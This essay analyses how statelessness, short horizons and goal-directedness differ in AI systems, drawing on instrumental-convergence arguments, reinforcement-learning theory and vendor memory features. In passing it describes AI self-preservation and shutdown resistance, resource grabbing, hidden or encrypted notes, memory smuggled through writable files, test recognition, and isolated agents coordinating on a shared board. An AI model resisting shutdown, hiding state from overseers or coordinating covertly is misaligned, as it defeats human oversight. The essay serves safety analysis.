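# Statelessness, myopia and goal-directedness as distinct properties of AI systems

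## Three properties that are often taken for one

A stateless AI system keeps nothing of its own from one use to the next. A myopic system optimizes only for what happens soon. A goal-directed system chooses actions because of the outcomes they lead to. All three properties come up in discussions of AI safety because each seems to affect whether a capable system would gather resources, resist shutdown or work towards something its users never asked for. The properties are easy to confuse, and people sometimes establish one and then claim another.

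The usual example is the chat assistant, which runs on a large language model, a program that learned from a huge body of writing how to continue a text. Because the model retains nothing after each request, some people argue that it cannot have lasting aims and so has no reason to protect itself. Their premise is about memory, but the claim that the model has no lasting aims is about horizon (whether anything far off can matter to what the system does) and, if it means no aims at all, about goals too. They offer evidence only for the claim about memory.

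The three properties are easy to confuse because they occur together in people and animals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) compared evolved organisms with engineered systems and listed continuity of existence and "world-oriented agency" as necessary for organisms but optional for machines. An animal must survive long enough to reproduce if it is to leave descendants, whereas a program can start on demand, do one task and stop. The comparison gives good reason to think that a designer could build a system with some of the properties and not others. It leaves open whether the properties occur separately in the systems that developers actually train, and Drexler himself wrote that the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviour "must be a real concern".

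### Memory

A call is one run of a system, from receiving an input to returning an output. During a call, a language model uses its weights and its context. The weights are numbers learned in training, and they stay the same from call to call until the developer installs a new version. The context is all the text or data the model receives in that call, including any transcript of earlier calls. A system is stateless if it keeps nothing of its own from one call to the next, so its output depends only on the current input, the fixed weights and chance.

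When an assistant seems to recall what a user wrote earlier, the application around the model has typically saved the conversation and sent it again with the new message. The model itself is stateless, but the system made up of the model and the saved transcript is not. Two people who disagree about whether "the assistant" has a memory may just disagree about whether the transcript is part of the assistant.

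In *The Resource Frame* (2026), Drexler described fleet learning, in which many running copies of a system share weight updates that draw on the experience of all of them. What happens in one call can then affect later calls through the weights, even if no copy stores anything itself. He described the result as continuity of knowledge without a persisting individual. Such a system is stateless between updates but not over longer periods.

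### Horizon

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward, usually model decisions over time as a Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the present state and action) and rewards (numbers that score each step). "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what came before.

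A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each input. A policy is memoryless if the action depends only on the current observation. In a Markov decision process with a fully visible state, a memoryless policy can be optimal. In textbooks such as Bista (2026), *Reinforcement Learning*, *s* denotes the state, *a* the action, *r* the reward, π the policy and γ the discount factor.

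The discount factor is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A policy that maximizes discounted reward is maximizing the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose one action pays 1 immediately and another pays 10 after five steps. With γ = 0.9, the delayed reward counts for 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, so the policy chooses the delayed reward. With γ = 0.5, it counts for about 0.3, so the policy takes the 1. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The policy has the same amount of memory in all three cases, and it could have none.

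Training often runs in episodes, which are stretches of interaction. The training process adds up rewards within each episode and starts again from zero in the next.

The horizon is how far ahead outcomes count in what is being optimized. People confuse it with the number of actions a system takes and with how far ahead the system predicts. A thermostat may switch a boiler on and off for twenty years while responding only to the current temperature. A climate model predicts decades ahead, but it does not select its outputs for their effects on the climate, so outcomes in those decades do not count in this sense. "Myopic" means having a short horizon. It can describe either the training process or the decision-making inside the trained system, and one can be myopic when the other is not.

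### Goals

A goal-directed system chooses actions because of the outcomes they lead to, so it changes its behaviour when reaching the same outcome requires a different action. Route-finding software does this when it picks another road because a bridge has closed, while a music box plays the same notes whatever happens around it. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much more a goal requires, but this rough definition is enough to state the argument that made goals a safety concern.

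That argument is about instrumental goals, which a system seeks because they help with its other goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) held that advanced AI systems would have "drives", or tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He included drives to protect the system from harm, to keep its utility function (its numerical measure of how good outcomes are) from being modified, and to acquire resources.

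Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he pointed out that a robot that is off plays no more games, so an action that lets someone turn it off scores very low by the robot's own measure. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so its harmless-looking goal gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the shutdown argument to a single conditional.

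The conditional begins with "if your goal is", a limit that is easy to miss because Omohundro also wrote that the drives would appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design". In the talk, he defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, and added that he did not care whether it used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. So "any design" covers any way of building a goal-seeking system, but not systems without goals.

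Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of situations and final goals (goals pursued for their own sake), so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he discussed are self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. His argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent has a final goal "that extends some way into the future". If the agent survives, it can probably do something later to further that goal, which gives it a reason to survive.

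Bostrom did not assume that an agent would value survival for its own sake. He also thought that software that can copy itself might place little value on any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals continued to exist.

How far the thesis holds is debatable. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested it with decision theory by supposing that an agent's basic desires arise at random. He found that such an agent's choices would have biases, including towards options that leave less to chance and towards preserving its present desires. The second bias agrees with Bostrom, but a bias is much weaker than a near-universal drive.

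### The eight combinations

Each property has two settings, so there are eight possible kinds of system. For a system with no goal, the table lists the horizon of the people or process that made it.

| Memory between calls | Horizon | Goal-directed | Example, or why the cell is hard to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Long | Yes | A chess engine that starts afresh for every move and searches for a line that wins the game |
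| No | Short | Yes | A chess program that looks one move ahead and picks whatever leaves it with the most material |
| No | Long | No | Hard to fill. Nearest case: a lookup table of perfect endgame moves |
| No | Short | No | A translation program that turns each sentence into another language |
| Yes | Long | Yes | Omohundro's chess robot, which counts the games it has won and acts to win more |
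| Yes | Short | Yes | A recommender that stores each user's clicks and shows the item with the best chance of a click now |
| Yes | Long | No | Hard to fill. Nearest case: an irrigation timer that steps through a watering plan for the whole season |
| Yes | Short | No | A running-average filter, which stores its last average and updates it with each new reading |

The chess engine in the top row is the clearest counterexample to the argument about the forgetful assistant. It receives a position (with castling rights and whatever else the rules require), searches ahead and returns a move, keeping nothing from the search for the next call. Yet every move works toward a checkmate that may be thirty moves away, and if the opponent blocks one line of attack, the next call finds another. The filter in the bottom row is the opposite case. It retains information from each call to the next for as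 long as it runs, but nobody would say it has a goal.

The two rows that combine a long horizon with no goal are awkward because, if nothing in the system weighs outcomes, the long horizon has to belong to something else. For the endgame table, it belongs to the computation that filled in the entries by working backwards from checkmate. For the timer, it belongs to the agronomist who drew up the plan. Both examples also require that someone can work everything out beforehand. This is possible for chess endings with a handful of pieces because they have a finite list of positions, but most long tasks have no such list. To succeed at those tasks, a system must find a new route when the expected one fails, and a system that does so reliably already fits the definition of goal-directed.

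The LessWrong post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* makes much the same claim. One objection is that a system can produce a plan without wanting to see it carried out. A participant in the post's discussion grants this, but replies that the original question was whether a system can do X "without wanting anything at all", not whether it can do X without wanting Y. The reply seems right. A planning service might return a twenty-year plan for a railway and have no tendency to get the railway built, but still search hard for a plan that scores well. The correlation does have exceptions, such as the endgame table, but they are probably rare, and rarer as tasks get longer and less predictable.

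A language-model assistant has no obvious row in the table. The model by itself gets a "no" for memory. The other two entries depend on how its developer trained it and what a given prompt asks for, so they can differ from what the one-reply-at-a-time format suggests. Drexler's 2019 report mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included maximizing the length of conversations. Such an objective rewards replies that keep the user talking, and most of that reward comes after the reply ends, even if the model behind each reply stores nothing.

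### Drexler's list of optional features

Drexler had drawn most of these distinctions in section 6.4 of the same report. He started from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's proof that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions must choose as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Drexler argued that this does not show that any competent system is an agent with far-reaching aims, because the conditions are very easy to meet. A system that does nothing meets them, and so does one that values all outcomes equally. A system that acts only once also meets them, because a single choice has no other choice to be inconsistent with.

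He then named four things that computational systems do not do necessarily "or even by default": act in an open world, value the receipt of rewards, accumulate state changes over time, and pursue outcomes beyond the completion of an immediate task. Accumulating state changes is memory, and pursuing outcomes beyond the immediate task concerns a system's horizon. Valuing reward is the closest of the four to goal-directedness, but it is narrower, since a chess engine pursues checkmate without valuing any reward signal. Acting in an open world concerns what a system can reach and corresponds to none of the three properties.

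Drexler's main illustration was a translator that is a fixed function from one string of text to another. More knowledge and better reasoning would improve its translations without giving it any of the listed features. One such system is enough to show that the features are optional, but it provides little evidence of how often they occur together when developers train systems for long, open-ended work.

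Drexler's 2026 essay covers similar ground but is less careful on one point. It lists continuity and goal-directedness separately among the features that organisms need and AI systems do not. Drexler also complains, fairly, that many writers apply instrumental convergence to any sufficiently intelligent system, when the thesis covers only systems that act on final goals. But his list has no entry for horizon, and in a note he describes final goals as long-term "by definition". A final goal can be short-term, since an agent can pursue for its own sake something that will be over in ten seconds. Bostrom would not have needed to suppose a goal that extends into the future if every final goal did.

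A developer who wants an assistant with no reason to gather resources or resist shutdown could give it no memory, shorten its time horizon, or try to build it without goals. Which of these would work?

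## What statelessness rules out, and how a function without memory can pursue a goal

A developer who takes the first option, no memory, has to decide which part of the system should keep no information between calls. A deployed language model usually runs inside an application with its own storage and users, and both can carry information from one call to a later one.

### Where state can sit

Programmers call this leftover information "state". In a Markov decision process, however, "state" means the present situation, so "stored state" is a safer name for the leftover information. There are at least seven places to look for it.

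| Place | Who writes it | Who can erase it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, through training | The developer, by retraining or replacing the model |
| Context | The application, which combines its own instructions with the user's messages and the model's earlier replies | The application, by leaving text out of the next call |
| Cached computation | The servers that run the model | The same servers, when the cache expires |
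| Product memory | The user, the model and the product's software | The user, one copy at a time, and the company |
| Files and tools | The model, the user and anyone else with access | Whoever controls the storage, and often the model |
| Other agents | The agents themselves, from messages they receive | Whoever runs those agents |
| Users | The users, by remembering or taking notes | Only the users |

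Most of what looks like memory in a chat assistant comes from the context. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's programming interface is stateless by default, so the application resends the whole conversation with every request. The application can also write the assistant's earlier turns itself, because the interface does not require them to come from the model. In late 2026 Anthropic was testing an alternative called message threads, in which its servers keep the conversation and the application sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request.

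OpenAI tells programmers that each request for text is "independent and stateless", and on the same page recommends its Responses API because it is stateful. Both are true because the service around the model stores the earlier turns and supplies them again. OpenAI still charges for all the earlier input each time, which is consistent with the model having to process it all again. By default the company saves each response for 30 days. A programmer can turn this off, or can use a conversation object, which has no such limit and works across sessions and devices. Google's Interactions API also stores requests unless the programmer opts out. With all three companies, then, "stateless" can describe a setting in the interface, and changing that setting does not change the model.

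Cached computation carries no extra information, although it looks like memory, because it all comes from text that the new prompt contains anyway. Processing a long prompt takes a lot of computation, so servers can keep the intermediate results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the default lifetime as five minutes, renewed each time a request uses the cache, and lists a one-hour option at a higher price. An older version of the documentation, Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)*, adds that reuse requires identical text and does not affect the output.

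Product memory is much more substantial. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that ChatGPT may use to personalize a reply. ChatGPT saves some memories when users ask it to and others on its own. Deleting a chat can leave behind a memory saved from it, so a user who wants to erase the information has to delete both, along with any copies in files or connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes the information come up less often but does not delete it from its source.

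Some of this material can also reach the weights. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. A user can later delete the chat, but cannot remove any effect it had on a model that OpenAI has already trained.

Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the model create, read, edit and delete files that last from one session to the next. The model requests each operation and the application carries it out, so the application's owner decides where the files are stored and can inspect, limit or remove them. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes a similar arrangement for Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Each session begins with a fresh context, but instructions written by the user and notes written by Claude carry over.

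The last two rows are easy to forget. A second agent or a person who received a message yesterday can repeat it today. A user who types "carry on with the second design we discussed" restores state that no server held.

Statelessness concerns what lasts between calls. Within a call, a language model has a working memory, which *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) calls implicit memory. It consists of the temporary results of the model's computation, which the system typically discards when the run ends. A call can be long, and statelessness doesn't limit how much the model can work out during it.

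### What statelessness prevents

A stateless model cannot keep private notes between calls. Suppose a model works out during one call that a particular user never checks the model's arithmetic. To affect tomorrow's call, that conclusion has to go into the reply, a file or some other channel outside the model, where somebody may be able to read, change or delete it. Otherwise, the model can only reach the conclusion again from whatever evidence is in tomorrow's input.

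State stored outside a model can still be unreadable to the person who holds it. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI returns this reasoning in encrypted form and asks programmers to send it back unchanged, and some models can then use it in later turns. The application's owner is therefore storing notes that they cannot read. This does not give the model a secret store of its own, because the owner can withhold the notes and OpenAI can presumably read them. Ordinary text may also carry information that its readers don't notice. Separately, calls may be able to coordinate without any message at all.

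A stateless model also has no record of its own to check the transcript against. The application can write the assistant's earlier turns, so a tester can place the model in the middle of a conversation that never happened and see what it does. A malicious user with the same access can do this too. The model may detect that the invented turns are out of character, but only from the text.

Statelessness makes repeated testing easier to interpret. If a tester sends the same input a thousand times, each call is a fresh draw from the same probabilities, and earlier calls cannot make the model more likely to detect that it is being tested. In a system with memory, the five-hundredth answer might differ from the first because of the 499 answers before it. A stateless model can still recognize a test by its content, and each of the thousand calls could do so independently.

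Statelessness also prevents drift from accumulated experience. A system that learns during use can change after its developers have approved it. With fixed weights and no stored state, the millionth call uses the same function as the first, and a user who spends an hour talking the model into bad behaviour does not affect anyone else's conversation. Drexler argued that learning and competence are separable in practice as well as in principle, and that the distinction matters for controlling AI. For example, a translation system can still translate well once its developer has switched off its ability to learn.

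This protection is narrower than it may sound. As the context fills up over a long conversation, the model's behaviour can shift even though its weights stay the same. If a developer trains the next version on logs from the present one, the present version's experience shapes the new weights. And a function that never changes may still behave quite differently when it meets new kinds of input.

These benefits are real, but they concern only what can pass from one call to another. Statelessness does not restrict what the function itself contains, which may include a complete plan.

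### Why the present state can be enough

Suppose a system can see which state it is in and must maximize discounted reward, with γ below 1, in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) state in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that every such problem has an optimal policy that is stationary, meaning the rule does not change over time, and deterministic, meaning it always gives the same action in the same state. Such a policy is memoryless, and no policy that uses memory can do better.

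The reason is in the Bellman equation, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of state *s*, meaning the highest total discounted reward that any policy can expect to collect from there on. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that *s′* is the next state. The sum is the expected value of the next state. The value of a state is thus the expected immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted expected value of the state that follows.

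The equation does not include the past. Singh and colleagues defined a state as all the information needed for predictions of future states to depend only on the present state and future actions. Two travellers may reach the same state, one directly and the other after an hour of wandering, but they face the same options with the same probabilities and rewards, so the same action is best for both. The second may have collected less reward on the way, but that difference is the same whichever action comes next, so it cannot affect which one is best.

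The future, on the other hand, is included in full, because V(s′) covers everything that can follow from the next state. Comparing single actions therefore accounts for rewards that may be a hundred steps away, so a policy can act for the long term without storing a plan. It needs only a correct ranking of the actions available now.

V is on both sides of the equation, but one can solve it by starting with any guess for the values, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on a single solution. A policy that takes the best action in every state earns those values. A policy with memory cannot do better, because at each step any policy can get at most an immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

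The result requires the state to include everything that affects which action is best. For instance, if a task has a deadline and the best action depends on how much time is left, the state has to include the time left. If the reward depends on an earlier event, the state has to include a record of that event.

### Five rooms and a three-line table

Suppose a robot moves along a row of five rooms, numbered 1 to 5. It starts in room 2 and moves one room left or right at each step. Entering room 1 gives a reward of 1, entering room 5 gives a reward of 10, and either ends the task. No other move gives a reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

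The values are easiest to calculate starting from the right. From room 4, one step right gives a reward of 10. From room 3, the same reward is one step further away, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. From room 2, it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, while going left gives a reward of 1.

| Present room | Value of going left | Value of going right | Best move, γ = 0.9 | Best move, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8.1 | Right | Left |
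| 3 | 7.29 | 9 | Right | Either |
| 4 | 8.1 | 10 | Right | Right |

(The values for going left from rooms 3 and 4 assume that the robot plays well afterwards, which means turning round and heading for room 5.)

The policy for γ = 0.9 is a lookup table with three lines: in room 2 go right, in room 3 go right, in room 4 go right. Suppose the operator starts a new computer process for each move. The first process receives the number 2, finds the right line, outputs "right" and shuts down, and the operator wipes the machine. The second receives 3 and does the same. The third receives 4 and takes the robot into room 5. None of the processes had any information about the others, yet together they gave up an immediate reward of 1 to get a reward of 10 three moves later.

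Moving right from room 2 has a reward of 0 and a value of 8.1. Someone who looked only at the rewards would see no reason for the process to make this move. They would be confusing reward with value, which Bista puts first in a list of practical pitfalls. The process moves right because of the value in the table, and whoever computed that value counted the later reward of 10.

With γ = 0, in the last column, the robot goes left from room 2 and takes the reward of 1. Both policies are memoryless and differ only in horizon. The best first move changes from left to right when γ rises above about 0.32, because 10γ² is then greater than 1.

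A memoryless policy also works when moves sometimes fail. If each attempted move fails with probability 0.2 and leaves the robot where it was, the same three lines are still optimal, and starting from room 2 is now worth about 7.5. A list of moves ("right, right, right") would fail after one slip unless something kept track of how far the robot had got. The table needs no such record because it gives a move for every room, however the robot got there.

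But the table is not goal-directed. Like the table of chess endings, it stores the results of somebody else's calculation. If a builder closes the door between rooms 3 and 4, the table will keep sending the robot into it indefinitely.

This problem goes away if each process receives a map of the rooms as well as the robot's position, and solves the Bellman equation from the map before it moves the robot. The first process receives a map with three open doors ahead and moves the robot right, to room 3. Then the builder closes the door. The second process receives a map on which room 5 is out of reach, computes that the best remaining option is room 1, and moves the robot left, to room 2. The third process moves it left again, and it collects the reward of 1. The function is still memoryless, and no process has any record of the change of plan. The robot still changed its route when the door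 closed, because each process chose its move by computing where the move would lead. A lack of memory clearly doesn't prevent this kind of behaviour, and the next section considers how far such behaviour justifies talk of a goal.

If this robot had a deadline, it would need more input than the room number. In room 2, the best move is right if three moves remain, but left if only two remain, because room 5 is then out of reach. The robot could use a memory of the moves it has made, but a display of how many are left would work just as well.

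### A sign seen once

The theorem assumes that the system sees the whole state, but in many real tasks it receives only an observation, which may be the same in two different states. Researchers call such a problem a partially observable Markov decision process.

Suppose the robot starts in a room with a sign that reads "left" or "right", each with probability one half. It then goes down a corridor to a junction with two exits. The exit named on the sign gives a reward of 10, and the other gives none. The robot can't see the sign from the junction, which looks the same in either case.

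A memoryless policy is right half the time. If it always goes left, it succeeds whenever the sign read "left". If it randomizes, going left with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ for any *p*. Better reasoning at the junction doesn't help, because the robot has no information there about what the sign read.

Either of two changes restores full success. The application can pass on the transcript, so that the process at the junction receives "the sign read 'right'" along with its present observation. Or the robot can leave a visible mark. Suppose the first room has a switch that controls a lamp over the junction. A policy succeeds every time if it turns the lamp on when the sign reads "right" and off when it reads "left", then goes right at the junction if the lamp is on and left if it is off. Each of its actions still depends only on the present observation.

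The first repair works in any environment. The full history of observations and actions can serve as the state, because it contains everything the system could have remembered about the world. If each call receives that history, a memoryless policy can do as well as any policy with memory. An application does this when it resends the whole conversation to a language model. The model loses only what the transcript leaves out, such as the reasoning behind an earlier decision.

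When nothing compensates for a lack of memory, a system can lose a large amount of reward. Singh and colleagues illustrated this with a problem that has two states, two actions and a single observation, so the system can never see which state it is in. In each state, one action earns a reward of R and moves the system to the other state, where the other action earns the reward. The wrong action gives a reward of −R and leaves the system where it is. The totals below use R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

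| Policy | What happens | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the true state | Gains 1 at every step | 10 |
| Alternates between the two actions | At worst loses 1 once, then gains 1 at every step | 8 |
| Memoryless, chooses at random | Averages 0 at every step | 0 |
| Memoryless, always takes the same action | At best gains 1 once, then loses 1 at every step | −8 |

Alternation needs only one bit of memory, to record which action is due. That bit raises the total from 0 to at least 8, and the gap grows without limit as R increases. Singh and colleagues concluded that there is no general basis for hoping that performance will decline gracefully as a problem departs further from the Markov assumption. Their example also shows that a policy without memory can benefit from randomness, although a fully visible problem always has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic.

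These worst cases do not show that a system without memory will usually do badly. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, noted that memoryless policies can perform fairly well in many partially observable problems. A developer therefore cannot count on statelessness to make a system bad at long tasks. How well the system does depends on how much of the relevant information it can see when it acts, and in an office, documents, emails and calendars often provide quite a lot of it.

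### Memory kept in the environment

The lamp over the junction is an example of what Peshkin and colleagues call stigmergy. The term comes from the study of insects, where the results of the insects' activity stimulate further activity. The paper's human examples are a grocery list, a string around a finger and a book left by the door as a reminder to take it to work. In each case a person changes what they will see later, so that a simple response to it can replace remembering.

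Their design turns this into a learning system by adding bits of external memory to the environment. Each observation includes these bits, and the system has actions that set or clear them. If there are enough bits, the best memoryless policy for this enlarged problem, together with the external memory, behaves optimally in the original problem.

One of their examples is a cart that has to drive to a loading point and back to an unloading point, where it collects a reward. The cart cannot see whether it is loaded, so in the middle of the track it must sometimes go right and sometimes left on the same observation. One bit solves the problem. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while it is set. At the loading point, it clears the bit and drives left until it is back.

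External memory has drawbacks. With *L* bits, a designer can add *L* actions that each change one bit, though writing to memory may then use up a turn. Or the designer can let the system rewrite all the bits with every move, which multiplies the number of possible actions by 2ᴸ. A robot with 4 moves and 3 bits would then have 32 actions. The system also has to learn both what to write and how to respond to it. Training may not find a good policy even if one exists. Peshkin and colleagues cite a proof by Littman that even finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every instance.

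Language models start with an advantage here because they have learned from a lot of writing in which people leave notes for later. Anthropic's memory tool makes note-taking explicit. When a programmer enables it, the interface automatically adds an instruction with a warning that the model's context "might be reset at any moment" and that the model may lose any progress it has not recorded. For software projects, Anthropic recommends that the model use the first session to set up a progress log, a checklist of features and a reference to any startup script. In each later session, the model reads these files first and updates the log before the session ends. A project can continue this way through any number of sessions, each with a fresh context, because the log carries a record of progress from one to the next.

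The memory tool is at least a labelled place to look for what a model has stored. But anything that one call can change and a later call can observe also serves as memory, including a program comment, a file name, a draft email or a calendar entry. If a developer disables the memory tool but leaves the model with write access to a shared folder, storing information for later calls becomes less convenient but remains possible. A memoryless system therefore gains memory from an environment it can write to, and it is useful to measure how much it can write and who else can see what it writes.

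Several agents can store and read information in the same place, which then serves as memory for all of them. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on a shared board (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Goals in the weights and goals in the prompt

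In the five-room example, each process receives only a room number, and the robot's preference for room 5 is stored in the table. In a language model, such a preference would be in the weights. If training has given a model a tendency to work towards some outcome, that tendency is present in every call, whether or not anyone mentions it. Deleting the transcript, the saved memories and the files does not change it.

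Other goals come from the prompt. If a user asks an assistant to find the cheapest train to Leeds, that goal is in the context, not in the model's settled preferences. A new call without the transcript contains no trace of the request. Like the sign in the first room, an instruction can guide a stateless model's later actions only if something supplies it again.

The distinction becomes precise if the robot gets a second input, a card that names the room it should reach. If the card says 5, the table sends the robot right from rooms 2, 3 and 4. If the card says 1, it sends the robot left from all three. The table now has six lines and can take the robot to either end, and the card determines which. In the notation of reinforcement learning, the original table is a policy of the form π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. The larger table has the form π(a | s,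 g), where *g* is a goal supplied as input.

Whoever assembles the context controls the second kind of goal and can change it between calls without changing the model. Anthropic's interface, for example, lets a programmer add a system instruction mid-conversation with the same authority as the instructions at the top. The programmer cannot change the fixed kind this way. They can write instructions against it, but those instructions compete with a tendency that remains after they are removed.

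One way to test whether a goal is in the weights or in the prompt is to keep the weights fixed, remove the instruction from the prompt and see whether the behaviour continues. This works for the robot, at least if its table has an entry for when there is no card. If the robot still heads for room 5, the preference is in the table. The result is harder to interpret for a language model, because the model can infer a likely aim from the rest of its context. If someone deletes the sentence "finish moving the database" but leaves a half-moved database and a checklist, the model can still infer most of the instruction.

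In practice, the two kinds of goal depend on each other. An instruction has an effect only because training gave the model a tendency, stored in its weights, to follow instructions. The weights can also hold a fixed tendency that appears only with certain inputs, such as trying to pass whenever the context looks like an exam. A goal that starts in a prompt can outlast the prompt. If a model copies its instructions into a memory file, a later session may take up the task after the user has deleted the conversation and lost interest, much as a saved memory in ChatGPT can survive the chat it came from.

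Statelessness therefore gives a developer a good deal of control over goals that come from the prompt, but none over goals in the weights, because every call begins with those. A goal from the prompt ends when nothing supplies it again, provided that somebody has found all the copies. A goal that a system takes up afresh in each call may still give it a reason to protect itself or gather resources. That depends on what the goal is and how far ahead it reaches, neither of which is determined by whether the system has memory.

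## What it takes for a system to have a goal

As long as every door is open, the two robots make the same moves, so an observer could not tell them apart. When the builder closes the door, the robot that solves its map afresh in every call turns round, while the robot with the three-line table keeps walking into the door. It seems natural to say that only the map-solving robot has a goal. Researchers disagree about whether to judge this by a system's behaviour or by how the system arrives at it. At least one definition also requires a long horizon, which would make goals and horizons less separate than they have looked so far.

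### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps them predict its behaviour. He called this the intentional stance. He contrasted it with the physical stance, in which people predict what a system will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quantifies the contrast. It describes a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an agent by the function it optimizes, then compares how well each description accounts for what a system did. Physics describes a falling stone better, because saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting"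 are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much easier to describe as an agent with the goal of winning, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the average probability of the observed actions under the goals being considered, with each goal weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. M_d is the corresponding average for device explanations. The formula assumes that the system was equally likely to be an agent or a device at the start. If M_g is 0.02 and M_d is 0.005, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.8. The model allows for some chance that an agent makes a wrong move at each step.

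Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ devices. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Some paths fitted the device description better, and others fitted the agent description better. A system that switched from one balloon to another could still count as an agent if it switched rarely.

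### Every behaviour maximizes something

All behaviour maximizes some utility function, so if that were enough for a system to have a goal, every system would have one. One can take whatever the system did, assign that history a utility of 1 and assign every other history 0. By this standard, a music box has the goal of playing exactly its own tune. This argument comes from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* restates it.

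The problem matters for some arguments that AI is dangerous. According to these arguments, a competent system will have consistent preferences, so it will maximize a utility function and therefore pursue goals in ways that threaten people. Grace (2021) explains that a notion of goal-directedness that fits all behaviour cannot imply a threat, because not all behaviour threatens people. A narrower notion might imply one, but consistency alone does not show that a system is goal-directed in that sense.

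Drexler's examples of systems that do nothing or act only once pass the consistency test because a system fails it only if no possible utility function fits its choices. A tester can call a stateless model many times and compare the results, even though each call may look like a system that acts only once. Suppose the model picks tea over coffee in one call, coffee over juice in another, and juice over tea in a third. No ranking of the three drinks fits these choices, but a utility function could still fit them if it ranked each drink together with the menu it came from. So the triviality problem returns unless something limits what a utility function may depend on, or makes complicated functions less plausible.

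Orseau and colleagues take the second course. In the most general version of their method, a description ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. A utility function that lists every note of the music box is about as long as a description of the mechanism, so the goal explanation has no advantage. But a computer program can turn any short description of a goal into behaviour. A device description can include this program, so it never has to exceed the agent description by more than the program's length. Orseau and colleagues suggest that the weights should also reflect computing time, which makes this shortcut less attractive.

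### A score for the mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, limit what the utility function may depend on. The observer chooses some variables in the world, such as whether a mouse gets a piece of cheese, and can leave the system's own actions out. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the amount by which a goal improves predictions of the system's decisions:

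MEG = max E[ Σ ( log p(d | s) − log 1/n ) ]

Here *d* is a decision, *s* is what the system observed and *n* is the number of options. The probability p(d | s) comes from a model of a system that pursues the goal. There is one such model for each achievable level of success, and taking the maximum selects the one that predicts best. Each model is as random as it can be at its level of success ("maximum entropy"), so it assumes nothing about the system beyond a goal and a degree of skill. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour.

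Suppose the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also assigns that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50 with natural logarithms. A random guess gives log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

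A mouse that moved away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because systematically avoiding something is no more likely to be an accident than pursuing it. Doubling the value of the cheese does not change the score. If the mouse's decisions cannot affect whether it gets the cheese, the score is 0.

The score measures the evidence that a system has a goal, which is not quite the same as how strongly the system pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues tested policities in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, policies that were optimal for the new task received lower scores. More policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the system was trying to reach the goal. The maximum possible score also rises with the number of decisions. Ten choices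 between two options can give up to 6.9, so a longer run of behaviour can score higher even if the system behind it is no more determined.

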